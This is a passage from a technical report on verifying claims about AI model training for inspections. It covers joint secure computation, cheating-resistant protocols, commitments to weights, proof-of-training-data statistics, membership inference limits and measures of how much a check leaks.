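Huang and colleagues consider the short delay unrealistic for most uses because two computers so close together usually belong to the same cloud company, which could combine their shares. This objection is weaker for an inspection, where the developer and inspector could connect their machines by cable in the same building and each guard their own. They have opposite interests, so neither has a reason to give its shares to the other.

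Ma and colleagues made Sigma, the function secret sharing system in the table, 1.24 to 1.5 times faster on BERT and GPT-style models and reduced the size of its keys by 20 to 24%. These gains are useful but far too small to close a gap of several thousand times. Their version also treats the weights as public unless the user adds protection for them, because companies mostly want this technology to hide customers' questions.

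Dong and colleagues' PUMA system can hide both. They ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on three servers without GPUs, with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds between them. The servers took 200 seconds and exchanged 1.8 GB to read eight tokens and produce one more. The output matched the ordinary model's. In tests on six smaller models, accuracy hardly changed.

PUMA splits each number into three shares and gives each of three servers two of them. This speeds up multiplication because each server can calculate a large part of the product alone and then send just one masked number. But any two servers together hold all three shares and can read everything, so in an inspection the third server would have to belong to someone who wouldn't help either side.

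Few researchers have trained models this way. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) report some of the clearest figures. They used three ordinary cloud servers with a delay of 0.5 milliseconds and MP-SPDZ, a software library by Marcel Keller. One of their models was a small image classifier from Keller and Ke Sun's work on secure training.

| Model | Weights | Training | Time |
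|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 10 passes over census records | 2 minutes |
| LeNet, for handwritten digits | 431,000 | 20 passes over the images | 2 hours |
| AlexNet, for small photographs | 3.9 million | 40 passes over the images | 15 hours |
| BERT, for questions about a text | 85 million | 1 pass over 2,500 texts, fine-tuning only | 5.4 days (extrapolated) |

### When one side breaks the rules

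Most of these figures come from semi-honest protocols, which are secure only if every party follows the rules. A party may study everything it receives but must not send false numbers. Both PUMA and the system from Ma and colleagues depend on this assumption, as do the training times in the table.

A developer with something to hide wouldn't follow the rules and could alter its share of the result. In the example with the triple, the developer and inspector ended up with shares of 18 and 17, which add up to 35. If the developer adds 10 to its share, the result becomes 45, and the inspector can't tell. If the result is a pass or fail stored as a single shared bit, the developer can turn a fail into a pass by flipping its share.

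To prevent this, some protocols attach a tag to every number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, and each side holds only a share of the key and of the tag. If the key is 23, the tag for 35 is 805, or 5 after dropping the hundreds. A developer who adds 10 to the result also has to add 230 to the tag, but can't work out that amount without the key. Real keys are too large to guess. The computers check the tags before they reveal a result and stop if one is wrong.

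The extra checking takes time, and how much depends on how many parties might cheat. Protocols that need most of the parties to be honest are often much faster than those that don't. A developer and an inspector alone can't rely on an honest majority, so they need the slower kind. Lycklama and colleagues used three parties because this allows the fastest protocols, but they still didn't test BERT training with a cheating-resistant protocol over a long-distance network, which they considered beyond current technology. Ma and colleagues point to SHARK, a 2025 system that uses function secret sharing and also withstands cheating, but it only runs trained models.

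As with an enclave, a developer could stop the calculation when it expects a bad result. Lycklama and colleagues therefore want audits to use protocols that show who stopped it. Because these protocols are slower, they suggest running the audit with a faster one first and repeating it with the slower one only if someone stops the first run.

The protocols may have security flaws. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026), which covers calculations with 11 to 63 parties, replaces one step of an earlier protocol because it leaked private information. Lycklama and colleagues avoided a common rounding shortcut that other researchers had shown to be insecure. Both sides would need time to examine a protocol before trusting their secrets to it.

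### Checking that the real weights went in

Even a cheating-resistant protocol only guarantees that the computers calculated correctly with the numbers they received. The developer could enter the weights of a harmless model, and the inspector would get a correct score for the wrong model. Nobody would notice, because shares of real weights look as random as shares of false ones. The developer could substitute false training data in the same way. Allen and colleagues treat keeping data secret, running the right program and getting data from the right source as separate problems, and secret sharing alone solves only the first.

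The developer should therefore commit to the weights in advance, and the computers should check the shares against the commitment. The obvious way is to jointly hash the weights and compare the result with the committed hash, but hash functions consist mostly of operations that are slow to do on shares. In one of Lycklama and colleagues' tests, checking the hashes for a single picture took more than 30 hours over a long-distance network.

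Their own system, Arc, avoids hashing. It treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. With three weights, 7, 2 and 4, the polynomial is

g(z) = 7z + 2z² + 4z³

The developer publishes a short commitment to this polynomial. Later, the check works as follows:

1. The developer enters the weights into the joint calculation as shares.
2. The parties choose a random number together, say 3.
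3. They calculate g(3) from the shares, which gives 21 + 18 + 108 = 147. This takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so each computer can do its part alone.
4. They reveal the result.
5. The developer proves that the committed polynomial also equals 147 at 3. The proof doesn't reveal the weights.

If the developer had entered 5 instead of 4, the result would have been 174 and the proof would have failed. Two different polynomials can agree at no more points than there are weights. Arc chooses from about 10^76 numbers, so with 405 billion weights the chance of hitting one of those points is below one in 10^60. The value 147 would reveal a little about the weights, so the developer adds a secret random number to it beforehand and commits to that number too.

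The check adds little to training time. It added 4 minutes to AlexNet's 15 hours, where hashing would have added almost 10 hours, and 11 minutes to BERT's 5.4 days. Running a finished model is much quicker than training it, so there the check takes at least ten times as long as the calculation itself, though still seconds to minutes. The commitments and signatures that link a model to its training data take up less than 500 bytes.

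Arc also limits the inspector to a list of tests that the parties agree on, and the computers reject any others. Otherwise, an inspector could use a hidden test to extract the developer's secrets.

Arc can't directly use the ordinary hashes of the weights in the training record, so a neutral data center would have to make the polynomial commitment from the recorded weights, as it would for FlashProve. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* found in 2025 that nobody had yet joined all the stages from data collection to a model's answers in this way.

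The computers that run an Arc calculation also sign the result together. An outsider can rely on the signature only if at least one of them was honest. A treaty partner who wasn't present may want stronger evidence. In a collaborative proof, the parties use their shares to produce a zero-knowledge proof together, and anyone can check it later without trusting them. The parties must do the work of generating that proof as well as the joint calculation.

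*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less compute-intensive way to detect a substituted model. The inspector hides three extra tokens in an encrypted question, already knowing the scores the real model gives for them. The developer can't tell which tokens are extra, so it has to run the right model on all of them. In tests, rounding differences changed the scores by at most 11 on the paper's scale, while one additional step of training changed them by at least 471.

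A developer guessing the positions of three extra tokens among 103 would succeed about once in 177,000 attempts. But if it skipped just one token, it would pass 97% of the time. The method also assumes that the weights are public, so that a trusted party can calculate the correct scores. In an inspection, the neutral data center would have to calculate them from the recorded weights and hide them from the developer.

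In February 2026, Pal and colleagues estimated that this approach, combined with Sigma, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. FlashProve came later, so an inspector who only wants to know which model is running now has less reason to choose joint computation for its speed. The main advantage of joint computation is that it also hides the questions.

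### What an inspector could run today

Computing simple totals jointly is already practical. Suppose a treaty limits the combined computing power that a country's developers may use for training. Each developer could split its FLOP total into shares, tied to its training record by a commitment. The computers would add the shares without exchanging any messages and then make a single comparison with the limit. The inspector would learn whether the country had kept to the limit, but not how much any company had used.

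The two sides can also compare lists that are both secret, even at the scale of the example. The inspector's list might contain classified documents that the developer isn't allowed to see. Each side scrambles the fingerprints of its passages with its own secret key, then swaps lists and scrambles the other side's list with its own key too. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so matching passages end up with the same value. The developer can shuffle the inspector's scrambled list before returning it, so that the inspector learns only the number of matches.

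With 15.6 trillion passages at 32 bytes each, the developer would send about 500 TB, which takes just under three hours over a 400-gigabit link. If one processor core can scramble 20,000 fingerprints a second, each side would need 1,000 cores for nine days. The text search in an enclave takes about seven hours on one server, so this method makes sense only if the two sides can't agree on an enclave. The developer would again have to commit to its data. Other tests of the training data could run the same way.

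Larger models take longer to test. A question takes seconds on BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights. PUMA needed about 25 seconds for each token read by a model with 7 billion weights. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the model in the example would take about 24 minutes per token. A short test with 1,000 tokens would take 17 days, which an inspector might accept for a few very sensitive questions. A test with 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take 47 years, compared with an estimated 65 hours for FlashProve on one GPU.

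GPUs would shorten this. Sigma, which runs on GPUs, processed a text with BERT-Base about 15 times faster than PUMA, not counting the time to prepare the keys. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different computer networks and numbers of parties, but a 15-fold speedup would cut the 47 years to about three. An inspector with a long list of secret questions for a large model would still do better to use an enclave in a guarded building.

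Repeating the training run jointly is infeasible. The fine-tuning of BERT took 5.4 days for about 320,000 tokens, which is 1.6×10^14 FLOP by the rule of thumb. At that speed, the 3.8×10^25 FLOP in the example would take about 3.4 billion years, and hardware ten million times as fast would still need 340 years. The weights also change with every update, so the parties would have to open a new masked copy each time, or almost 4 million TB in total. Checking only a sample of the updates would also take too long, since a single update on 16 million tokens would take about 3,500 years at the BERT speed.

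## Testing claims about the training data without seeing the data

When repeating or proving every update would take too much compute, an inspector can look for evidence about the training data that takes less. Training on a text leaves traces in the weights, and a program can search the batches that the developer committed to. Which kind of evidence helps depends on the claim.

The developer may claim that it used certain data, such as the batches in its record or safety examples that a regulator requires. It may claim that it left data out, such as the works on the exclusion list in the example. Or it may claim that the data has an overall property, for instance that at most 1% of the text is about virology. Traces in the weights can support a claim of use, because a model usually predicts a text better after training on it. A lack of traces, such as a high loss on a listed book, is only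 weak evidence of exclusion. To check a share such as the 1%, a program has to read the data itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robust tests of training data, including tests to show that a developer did not use a given text, as a subject for future research.

### Matching the recorded batches to the checkpoints

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe "proof of training data", a way for a developer to show that it trained a model on the data it declared. The inspector receives the data, code and checkpoints and keeps them confidential. The paper leaves hiding them from the inspector to later work, but suggests using hashes and a trusted, isolated cluster, as in Shavit's proposal.

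They begin by taking the order of the data out of the developer's hands. Other researchers had shown how to build or reorder batches so that an update moves the weights in a chosen direction. A developer could use this trick to write an innocent record that ends at the weights of a model it really trained on forbidden text. Choi and colleagues therefore derive the order from the data:

seed = hash(hash of text 1, hash of text 2, …, hash of the last text, a random number)

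A public random number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the texts. Changing one letter in one text gives a different seed and an unrelated order. While choosing the data, the developer doesn't know what the weights will be when the model trains on a given batch, so it can't tailor the batch to them. The last texts in the order serve as a validation set, which the developer must not train on.

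A developer that changes its mixture during the run, as Meta did, can calculate a new seed for each new portion of data, as long as the portion is too large for anyone to try all its possible orders. Like other early commitments, the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

The inspector then checks whether the checkpoints fit this order, using a simple measure:

memorization of a text = average loss on the validation texts − loss on the text

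Suppose the average loss is 2.50 per token on the validation texts and 2.44 on a text from a recent batch. The model's memorization of that text is the difference, 0.06. If it was 0.01 at the previous checkpoint, the increase of 0.05 suggests that the developer trained on the text after that checkpoint.

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose makers had released the exact data order. On average, memorization of a stretch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. The pattern disappeared when they compared the GPT-2 checkpoints with a false data order. The pattern was clearer in larger models. In the smallest Pythia model it grew faint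 towards the end of training, as the learning rate fell, but in the largest it remained visible.

The inspector can test this by sampling texts from one segment and counting how many have a jump above the median for the whole data set. If the developer declared the wrong batches, about half will, and the chance that at least 70 out of 100 will is about one in 25,000.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that a finished model retains traces of the order in which it saw its training texts. They wanted to help developers prove that someone else's product is built on their model. For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, they compared how well the model predicted the original training texts with the order of those texts in training. The models tended to predict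 later texts better. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. An independently trained model showed almost no correlation.

The probability that an unrelated model would show this correlation by chance is exact if the developer shuffled the data at random, because such a model would not systematically favor later texts. An inspector could use the test to confirm that a finished model came from the recorded run, without any intermediate checkpoints. The correlation doesn't rule out training on data missing from the record.

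### Omitted and added data

A developer might declare more data than it used, for example to claim safety training that it skipped. To detect this, Choi and colleagues look at the texts the model seems to have memorized least. They set a cutoff so that 10% of validation texts have smaller jumps in memorization. If the developer used all the data it declared for a segment of training, hardly any of the segment's declared texts should fall below the cutoff. If it skipped half of them, about 5% would, because the skipped texts behave like validation texts. Dividing 5% by 10% gives 50%, an upper bound on the skipped share.

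With GPT-2 and 1% of the texts, this bound separated honest segments from those in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. It worked for the two larger Pythia models but was too loose for the smallest. Because it is only an upper bound, a high value doesn't prove cheating, but it gives the inspector a reason to repeat the segment.

Added data is harder to find, because the inspector can't measure memorization of texts that nobody has declared. Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one GPT-2 segment, and in another test added 5% computer code. The memorization test on the declared texts showed nothing unusual, but the weights moved further than in neighboring segments, and repeating the training for that segment revealed the extra data. A developer could keep the movement normal by dropping some declared texts, but the test for omitted data might then reveal this.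 If the developer added a little data to every segment, no segment would stand out, but repeating a few random ones would probably reveal the extra data.

The developer can also splice two runs together, declaring the start of an innocent run and continuing with checkpoints from a model trained on other data. The splice leaves a jump in the weights, which Proof-of-Learning looks for, and the later checkpoints show no memorization of the earlier batches. If the developer bridges the gap with averages of the two models, those checkpoints show no fresh memorization of the batches it declares for them.

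Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that it cannot yet detect copyright violations. The first limitation applies to the exclusion list in the example. A segment of 1,000 updates contains about 16 billion tokens, so 100 million forbidden tokens would add 0.6% to it. The smallest addition they tested was about 3%, in the smallest Pythia model.

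In tests by Liu and Sharma, the statistical method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added sequences, but repeating a random 1% of updates could. This agrees with the findings of Choi and colleagues, who also relied on repeated segments to expose additions.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a different set of statistics in 2,700 training runs of three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The person training the network reported figures about each update, such as the size of the gradient. When a forger replayed figures from a genuine run, no statistical detector in the study could distinguish the forgery from honest work. Repeating randomly chosen segments of the training did expose it. Choi and colleagues' method is stronger because the inspector calculates the figures from the checkpoints instead of accepting them from the developer. But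 no experiment has tested it against a well-funded opponent who trains just enough on the declared data to leave the expected traces. An inspector should therefore use these statistics to choose which segments to repeat.

### Membership inference

Sometimes the inspector has only the finished model and a text. Testing whether the text was in the training data is called membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues trained a second model to recognize how a classifier's predictions differ between examples it has trained on and examples it hasn't. For a language model, the simplest test measures the loss on the text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is below a chosen limit.

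The limit has to be low enough that the test rarely gives a false positive. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish this for a large commercial model. The false-positive rate is the probability that the test result is "used" when the developer trained in the same way but without this text. Measuring it takes many models that differ from the real one only in lacking the text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data, and even someone who did could not pay for the training. In the example, each model would need a full training run, and measuring a rate of about 1% would take hundreds of runs.

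Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from other texts that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues examine the main ways of choosing them:

- Articles published after the developer stopped collecting data mention newer events, so the model may react to their date and not to whether it has seen them.
- Articles from just before and just after the cutoff resemble each other more. But the developer may have collected that source years earlier, in which case it used neither group and the test has nothing to find.
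- Unpublished drafts of the same work avoid both problems, but publication changes the rest of the internet. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still expect the name "Harry Potter" more than a name from a discarded draft, because it has read reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages.

Averaging over other texts also fails to measure the false-positive rate for the text in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which half of all models would have a suspiciously low loss without training on it. The true false-positive rate for that text is 50%, but an estimate from other unseen texts could be zero.

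Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference tests often flag examples that merely resemble training examples. A developer accused on the basis of such a test could show a court how often it wrongly flags examples similar to the disputed one.

Even when the false-positive rate is known, false flags can outnumber correct ones if the inspector tests many documents. Suppose the exclusion list contains 10,000 documents and the false-positive rate is 1%. If the developer used none of them, the test still flags about 100. If the developer used 50 and the test catches one in five of those, it flags about 10 correctly and about 100 falsely, so about ten in eleven flagged documents were not used.

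The inspector could judge the developer by the total number of flags instead of by individual documents. If the false positive rate were exactly 1% and errors were independent, an innocent developer would get between 80 and 120 flags 19 times out of 20, so 300 would be strong evidence of cheating. But if the real rate on these documents is 3%, an innocent developer should expect 300. The inspector therefore can't interpret the total without knowing the false positive rate, which Zhang and colleagues say nobody can measure.

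The loss proof by Liang and colleagues doesn't help with this, because it can't show how low the loss would have been without the text.

### Tests with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sound under mild assumptions. One is a random marker. Suppose the inspector draws one string at random from a list of a million meaningless ones and hides it in a document, for example in the invisible part of a web page. After training, a program calculates the model's loss on all million strings and ranks them. If the developer didn't use the document, the model has no connection to the draw, and the hidden string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. In general, for a string among the k lowest losses,

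false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible strings

If a model was not trained on the string the inspector drew, the chance that it ranks that string in the top ten is at most one in 100,000. No other model has to be trained to establish this, because the randomness comes from the inspector's draw. The million strings might total ten million tokens, less than one batch in the example.

Markers help only with documents that the inspector can alter before the developer collects them. A government could plant markers in files it fears might leak, but not in books that people have already copied for decades. A developer can also remove markers, by accident or on purpose. Meta, for instance, stripped formatting marks from its data. A model may not memorize a string that appears only once in its training data, so failing to find a marker in the model doesn't prove that the developer left the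 document out.

The owner of a text can instead watermark it by spreading a signal through the wording. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the text uses green words slightly more often than chance would predict. A model trained on enough of this text also comes to favor green words. Zhang and colleagues cite research that could detect this bias when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. In the example, 5% is 780 billion tokens, 7,800 times the size of the exclusion list.

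The remaining kind of evidence is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Here too, Zhang and colleagues compare what the tester tried with what the model could have written. If a short prompt has billions of plausible continuations and the model produces the one in the original text, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) adds that, as a safeguard, testers should run the same procedure on texts the model has never seen, where it should find nothing. It also warns that confirming a text was never in the training data is often difficult.

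Extracting a passage from a model is good evidence that the model learned from the text in some form, but not that the developer used the original. This limits extraction as a test of an exclusion list. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed a set of extracted passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still complete 40% of them word for word. Shorter, overlapping fragments of a passage can be enough for a model to assemble the whole.

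### Searching for text that should be absent

Fewer methods can show from the model alone that a data set was not used in training. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, compare two models by using each to rank the words of a data set from most to least expected. The rankings agree more closely when neither model was trained on the data than when one was. They report that the test ruled out training use for every data set they tried, without false positives, and it needs only the models' scores for each token. An inspector would still need a suitable comparison model known not to have been trained on the data. The test also judges a data set as a whole, so a developer that used five books out of a thousand might pass.

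Searching the data itself is more reliable. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows that this is practical at considerable scale. For an experiment with OLMo 2, an openly documented language model, researchers needed documents that were not in its training data. They used fingerprints to search all 8.3 TiB of the released training data for shared passages of at least 40 words, and had to replace 156 candidate documents. They note that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. The data in the example is about seven times as large as OLMo 2's.

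A search can prove that a model didn't train on a text only if the searched files are the ones used in training. In *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), researchers wanted to confirm that GPT-2 had not trained on the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages. They looked for exact matches, read every entry that mentioned Enron and searched for a list of secrets from the emails, and found no copy. But they searched an open imitation of GPT-2's data, because OpenAI never released the original, so the result is good evidence rather than proof. An inspector avoids this problem by checking every block against the commitments in the training record, as the search program in the enclave does. The record's dates can also settle some cases without a search, since a developer can't have trained on a text written after the run ended.

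### Near copies and secret lists

A developer can easily defeat a search for identical 50-token passages by changing one token in every 40, because every 50-token passage then contains at least one change. If the search uses eight-token passages instead, these edits affect only eight of every 40 passages, so 80% still match. The program could flag a document if it contains, say, a third of the eight-token passages from any page of a listed book.

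Short passages also match text that wasn't copied from the books, because many people write the same common phrases. The program therefore has to count how many matches occur close together, and the two sides should test the limit on reviews and essays that quote the books legitimately. Translations and summaries share few word sequences with the original, so finding them requires a language model that compares meanings, which takes much more computing and makes its own mistakes. If the 15.6 trillion tokens form about 15 billion documents, a comparison that wrongly flags one document in 10,000 would produce 1.5 million false alarms.

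If the list is also secret, the two sides can compare scrambled fingerprints, as described for joint computation. This private matching works well for long, exact passages. But the inspector learns only the number of matches and can't tell whether 1,000 short matches came from one copied chapter or from 1,000 unrelated documents. An enclave is better for checking a secret list of works that the developer might have paraphrased.

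Sampling reduces the data transfer and computation needed for private matching. The two sides can agree to compare only fingerprints whose value is divisible by 100, which leaves about 1% of them. This cuts the transfer from 500 TB to 5 TB and the scrambling from nine days to about two hours on the same 1,000 cores. A listed book of 100,000 tokens still has about 1,000 fingerprints in the comparison, and a single page of 500 tokens would be missed only about once in 100 times. If the developer knew in advance which fingerprints would be compared, it could change one word in each of those passages to avoid a match, so the inspector should supply a random key for the fingerprints after the developer has committed to the data.

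The developer also needs protection, because an inspector could fill the secret list with a competitor's documents to learn where the developer gets its data. The inspector should commit to the list beforehand, and both sides should agree on its length and on who may examine it if a dispute arises.

### Shares and sources

To check a claim about what share of the training data is of a certain kind, a program can classify a random sample of the committed data. Suppose the developer claims that less than 1% of the text is about virology, and the program checks 10,000 random passages. If the true share were exactly 1%, it would find about 100 virology passages. If the inspector accepts the claim only when the program finds 83 or fewer, a developer whose true share is 1% or more passes less than 5% of the time, and one whose share is 0.5% almost always passes. The total size of the dataset barely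 affects these odds, as with sampled training segments.

The classifier's mistakes can matter more than the sample. If it recognizes 90% of the virology passages but also flags 1% of everything else, a developer with a true share of 0.5% appears to have 1.4% and fails. The inspector can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

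In this case, (1.445% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives 0.5%. The classifier's error rate, unlike that of membership inference, can be measured, because the data still exists and people can check the classifier's decisions on some of it. Estimating a rate of 1% requires people to read a few thousand passages of the developer's data, so this should happen in the neutral data center. The inspector should choose the classifier after the developer has committed, because a developer who knew which classifier would be used could reword the text until the classifier missed it.

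Duddu and colleagues' enclave programs already sign statistics of this kind, and ZkAudit can prove them for small data sets.

Some properties concern where the text came from, such as whether its owners allowed its use, and the batches don't contain this information. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes C2PA, an industry standard for signed records that travel with a file and can state whether its creator permits AI training. The signature covers the original file, so it doesn't cover the text after cleaning or cutting. The paper also says that current systems don't fully verify the step from raw files to the finished training set. A developer could commit to the signed originals and the cleaning program, and an enclave could repeat the cleaning for a random sample and compare the output with the recorded batches.

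### What each test has to read

| Test | What the program reads | Where it can run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization of recent batches | Checkpoints, a sample of the batches, validation texts | Neutral data center | Small additions |
| Correlation with training order | Final weights, a sample of the data in order | Neutral data center | Any added data |
| Membership inference | Final weights or token scores, the suspected text | Neutral data center, or a proof of the loss | Texts the model barely memorized |
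| Random markers | Final weights, the list of possible markers | Neutral data center | Documents without a marker |
| Text search | All batches, the exclusion list | Enclave | Paraphrases and translations |
| Private matching | Scrambled fingerprints of both lists | Both sides' own computers | Near copies |
| Classifier on a sample | Random passages from the batches | Enclave | Text that fools the classifier |

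Except in private matching, the program can release a single word if the two sides fix the limits in advance. For private matching, they would have to add a joint comparison so that the inspector sees only whether the count exceeds the limit.

The memorization test needs the most data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests add about 1.3% to the original computation if the inspector samples 1% of the texts, which in the example is about two weeks on 1,000 H100s. Reading the 1,150 checkpoints takes only about five hours over a 400-gigabit link, because the test doesn't need the optimizer's averages. For the largest Pythia model, 0.1% of the texts was enough to show the memorization pattern, and a sample that small would shorten the two weeks to about a day and a half.

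The program also has to rule out false alarms before it releases a verdict. If it flagged honest segments 1% of the time, it would flag about 12 of the 1,150, and repeating those would take the same machines another two weeks. It should repeat the flagged segments inside the building and report a failure only if the weights don't match. If it released the list of flagged segments, the inspector would learn when training behaved unusually, which might reveal changes in the data mixture or the learning rate.

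## Measuring and limiting what a check gives away

A program that reports one word instead of a list of flagged segments reveals much less to the inspector, and both sides can calculate how much less by measuring the leakage in bits. One bit is what a person learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely.

### The bit bound

Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, measures a leak by how much it helps someone who has a single chance to guess the secret:

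leakage in bits = log2(chance of a correct guess after the check ÷ chance before it)

Suppose the secret is one of 1,024 equally likely settings, so the inspector has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it. A pass or fail can lead the inspector to at most two different guesses, one for each answer, which raises the chance to 2 in 1,024 at most. A check with N possible outputs can lead to at most N different guesses. Hence:

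leakage ≤ log2(N)

A series of k pass/fail verdicts has 2^k possible outcomes, so it reveals at most k bits. Smith proves that when all secrets are equally likely and the same secret always produces the same output, the leak is log2(N) bits, where N is the number of possible outputs.

N must count every outcome the inspector can tell apart. A pass/fail check that can also end without a verdict has three outcomes and can leak about 1.6 bits. A score on a test of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits, while a list of which questions the model got right could carry 1,000 bits. Written answers can carry even more, because each token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can convey up to 17 bits.

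The weights in the running example contain 405 billion × 16 bits, or about 6.5×10^12 bits. Even if someone had rigged the program so that every verdict gave away one bit of the weights, an inspector receiving one verdict per second would need about 205,000 years to collect them all.

This comfort depends on the program never releasing anything more, even rarely. Smith illustrates the danger with two programs that handle a secret number. For a secret of 80 bits, they work like this:

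- Program A outputs the whole secret one time in eight and the number 1 the rest of the time.
- Program B always outputs the last 11 bits of the secret.

A's output reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while B's always leaves 2^69 possibilities. The traditional measure averages over all outcomes, so A scores as slightly safer, with a leak of 10.2 bits against 11 for B. By Smith's measure, A leaks 77 bits and B leaks 11. An inspection program that normally prints one word but writes part of its memory to a log when it crashes has the same flaw as A.

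### Small secrets

The learning rate schedule may be very valuable to a rival yet take only a few dozen bits to write down. An inspector can identify one of 1,024 candidate settings from ten yes-or-no verdicts by asking whether the learning rate is above the middle candidate, then repeating the question on the remaining half until one candidate is left.

How much a series of questions reveals depends heavily on the type of question. If the inspector could only ask "is it exactly this value?", ten questions would raise the chance of a correct guess to 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Smith makes the same comparison between searching by halves and guessing a password. One question of either type leaks one bit, so measuring a single question doesn't show how much a series will reveal. Smith regarded this as an unsolved weakness of the measure.

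The FLOP total is another small secret. There are about 231 steps of 1% between 10^25 and 10^26, so eight verdicts on well-chosen thresholds would locate a total in that range to within 1%. No developer would knowingly agree to eight thresholds in one inspection, but a developer that answers to several regulators with different limits could reveal the same information piece by piece if the regulators shared their results.

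### What else reaches the inspector

As with the information barriers used in warhead inspections, both sides intend the check to reveal only its verdict, but the inspector also sees how the check is carried out.

Every proof comes with a public statement of what it proves, which zero knowledge doesn't hide. FlashProve and zkLLMPoT make the architecture public, and the protocol by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reveals the exact FLOP total and the number of layers. Anyone who holds the certificate designed by Liu and Sharma can count the updates and check whether a given sample was in the training data, so an inspector could test an unlimited number of samples.

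Proofs that take less computation can reveal more about the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover shows the inspector a few entries from the record of a model's calculations. A hundred 16-bit entries would reveal 1,600 bits of the model's internal values.

The agreed program can contain secrets too, because letting the inspector read the training code reveals most of the developer's training recipe. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this for tests of finished models. Each side may black out parts of its code, and the enclave ensures that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The other side then knows that the hidden code can't steal anything, but not that it does what its owner claims.

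Timing can reveal facts that no message contains. The developer in the example sends the inspector an entry in the hash chain every 1,000 updates. With batches of 8 million tokens, an entry arrives about every 49 minutes, and after the switch to 16 million, about every 99 minutes. The inspector can therefore see when the batch size doubled and when the run paused or ended. Anthropic has warned that FlashProve's proving time could similarly leak information about the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list processor caches, GPU performance counters and intercepted traffic among the ways secrets could escape from an enclave.

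The size of a message can reveal just as much. An inspector who asks for one block of a checkpoint also gets the 20 neighbouring hashes on its path to the Merkle root. There is one hash for each round of pairing, so the file must have between 524,289 and 1,048,576 blocks. If each block is one megabyte and each weight takes two bytes, the model has between 262 and 524 billion weights.

An inspector can estimate a cluster's size from how often its hardware fails. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use Meta's figures to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, eight unexplained gaps a day in another developer's record would suggest about 16,700 GPUs. Over two months, the random error in the count would be about 5%, but clusters also differ in reliability, which adds further error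 to the estimate.

Finally, the inspector can combine all this with public knowledge. The article in War on the Rocks lists power consumption, satellite images, hiring and publications as examples. It adds that the inspected side must also consider what an adversary could infer from stored answers with future analysis tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly note that a thief can keep a stolen copy of encrypted weights until someone finds a way to decrypt it.

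### What an inspector could work out in the example

Meta's published fit gives about 41 training tokens per weight for a run of this size. An inspector who assumes that another developer used the same ratio for a dense model can convert a FLOP total into a number of weights:

weights ≈ √(total FLOP ÷ (6 × 41))

| What the inspector knows | Estimated number of weights |
|---|---|
| The run was between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | 200 to 640 billion |
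| One path of 20 hashes from a checkpoint | 260 to 520 billion |
| The exact FLOP total | about 390 billion |
| The exact total and 1.15 million updates, with a guess of 16 million tokens for each | about 340 billion |
| The same, plus the time between entries in the hash chain | about 405 billion |

The true figure is 405 billion. Counting the updates makes the estimate worse at first, because the inspector wrongly assumes a constant batch size. The time between entries corrects this by showing that about the first 359,000 updates used batches half as large as later ones. These facts don't come close to revealing the weights, but together they give the size of the model, the number of tokens and the batch schedule.

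The same numbers give an estimate of the run's cost. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, its roughly 26 million GPU-hours cost about $53 million. An inspector who knew only that the run was between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would estimate $14 million to $139 million. Both estimates leave out failed experiments, staff and post-training. If the inspector also verified the register of chip-hours, dividing the FLOP total by those hours would reveal the 41% efficiency.

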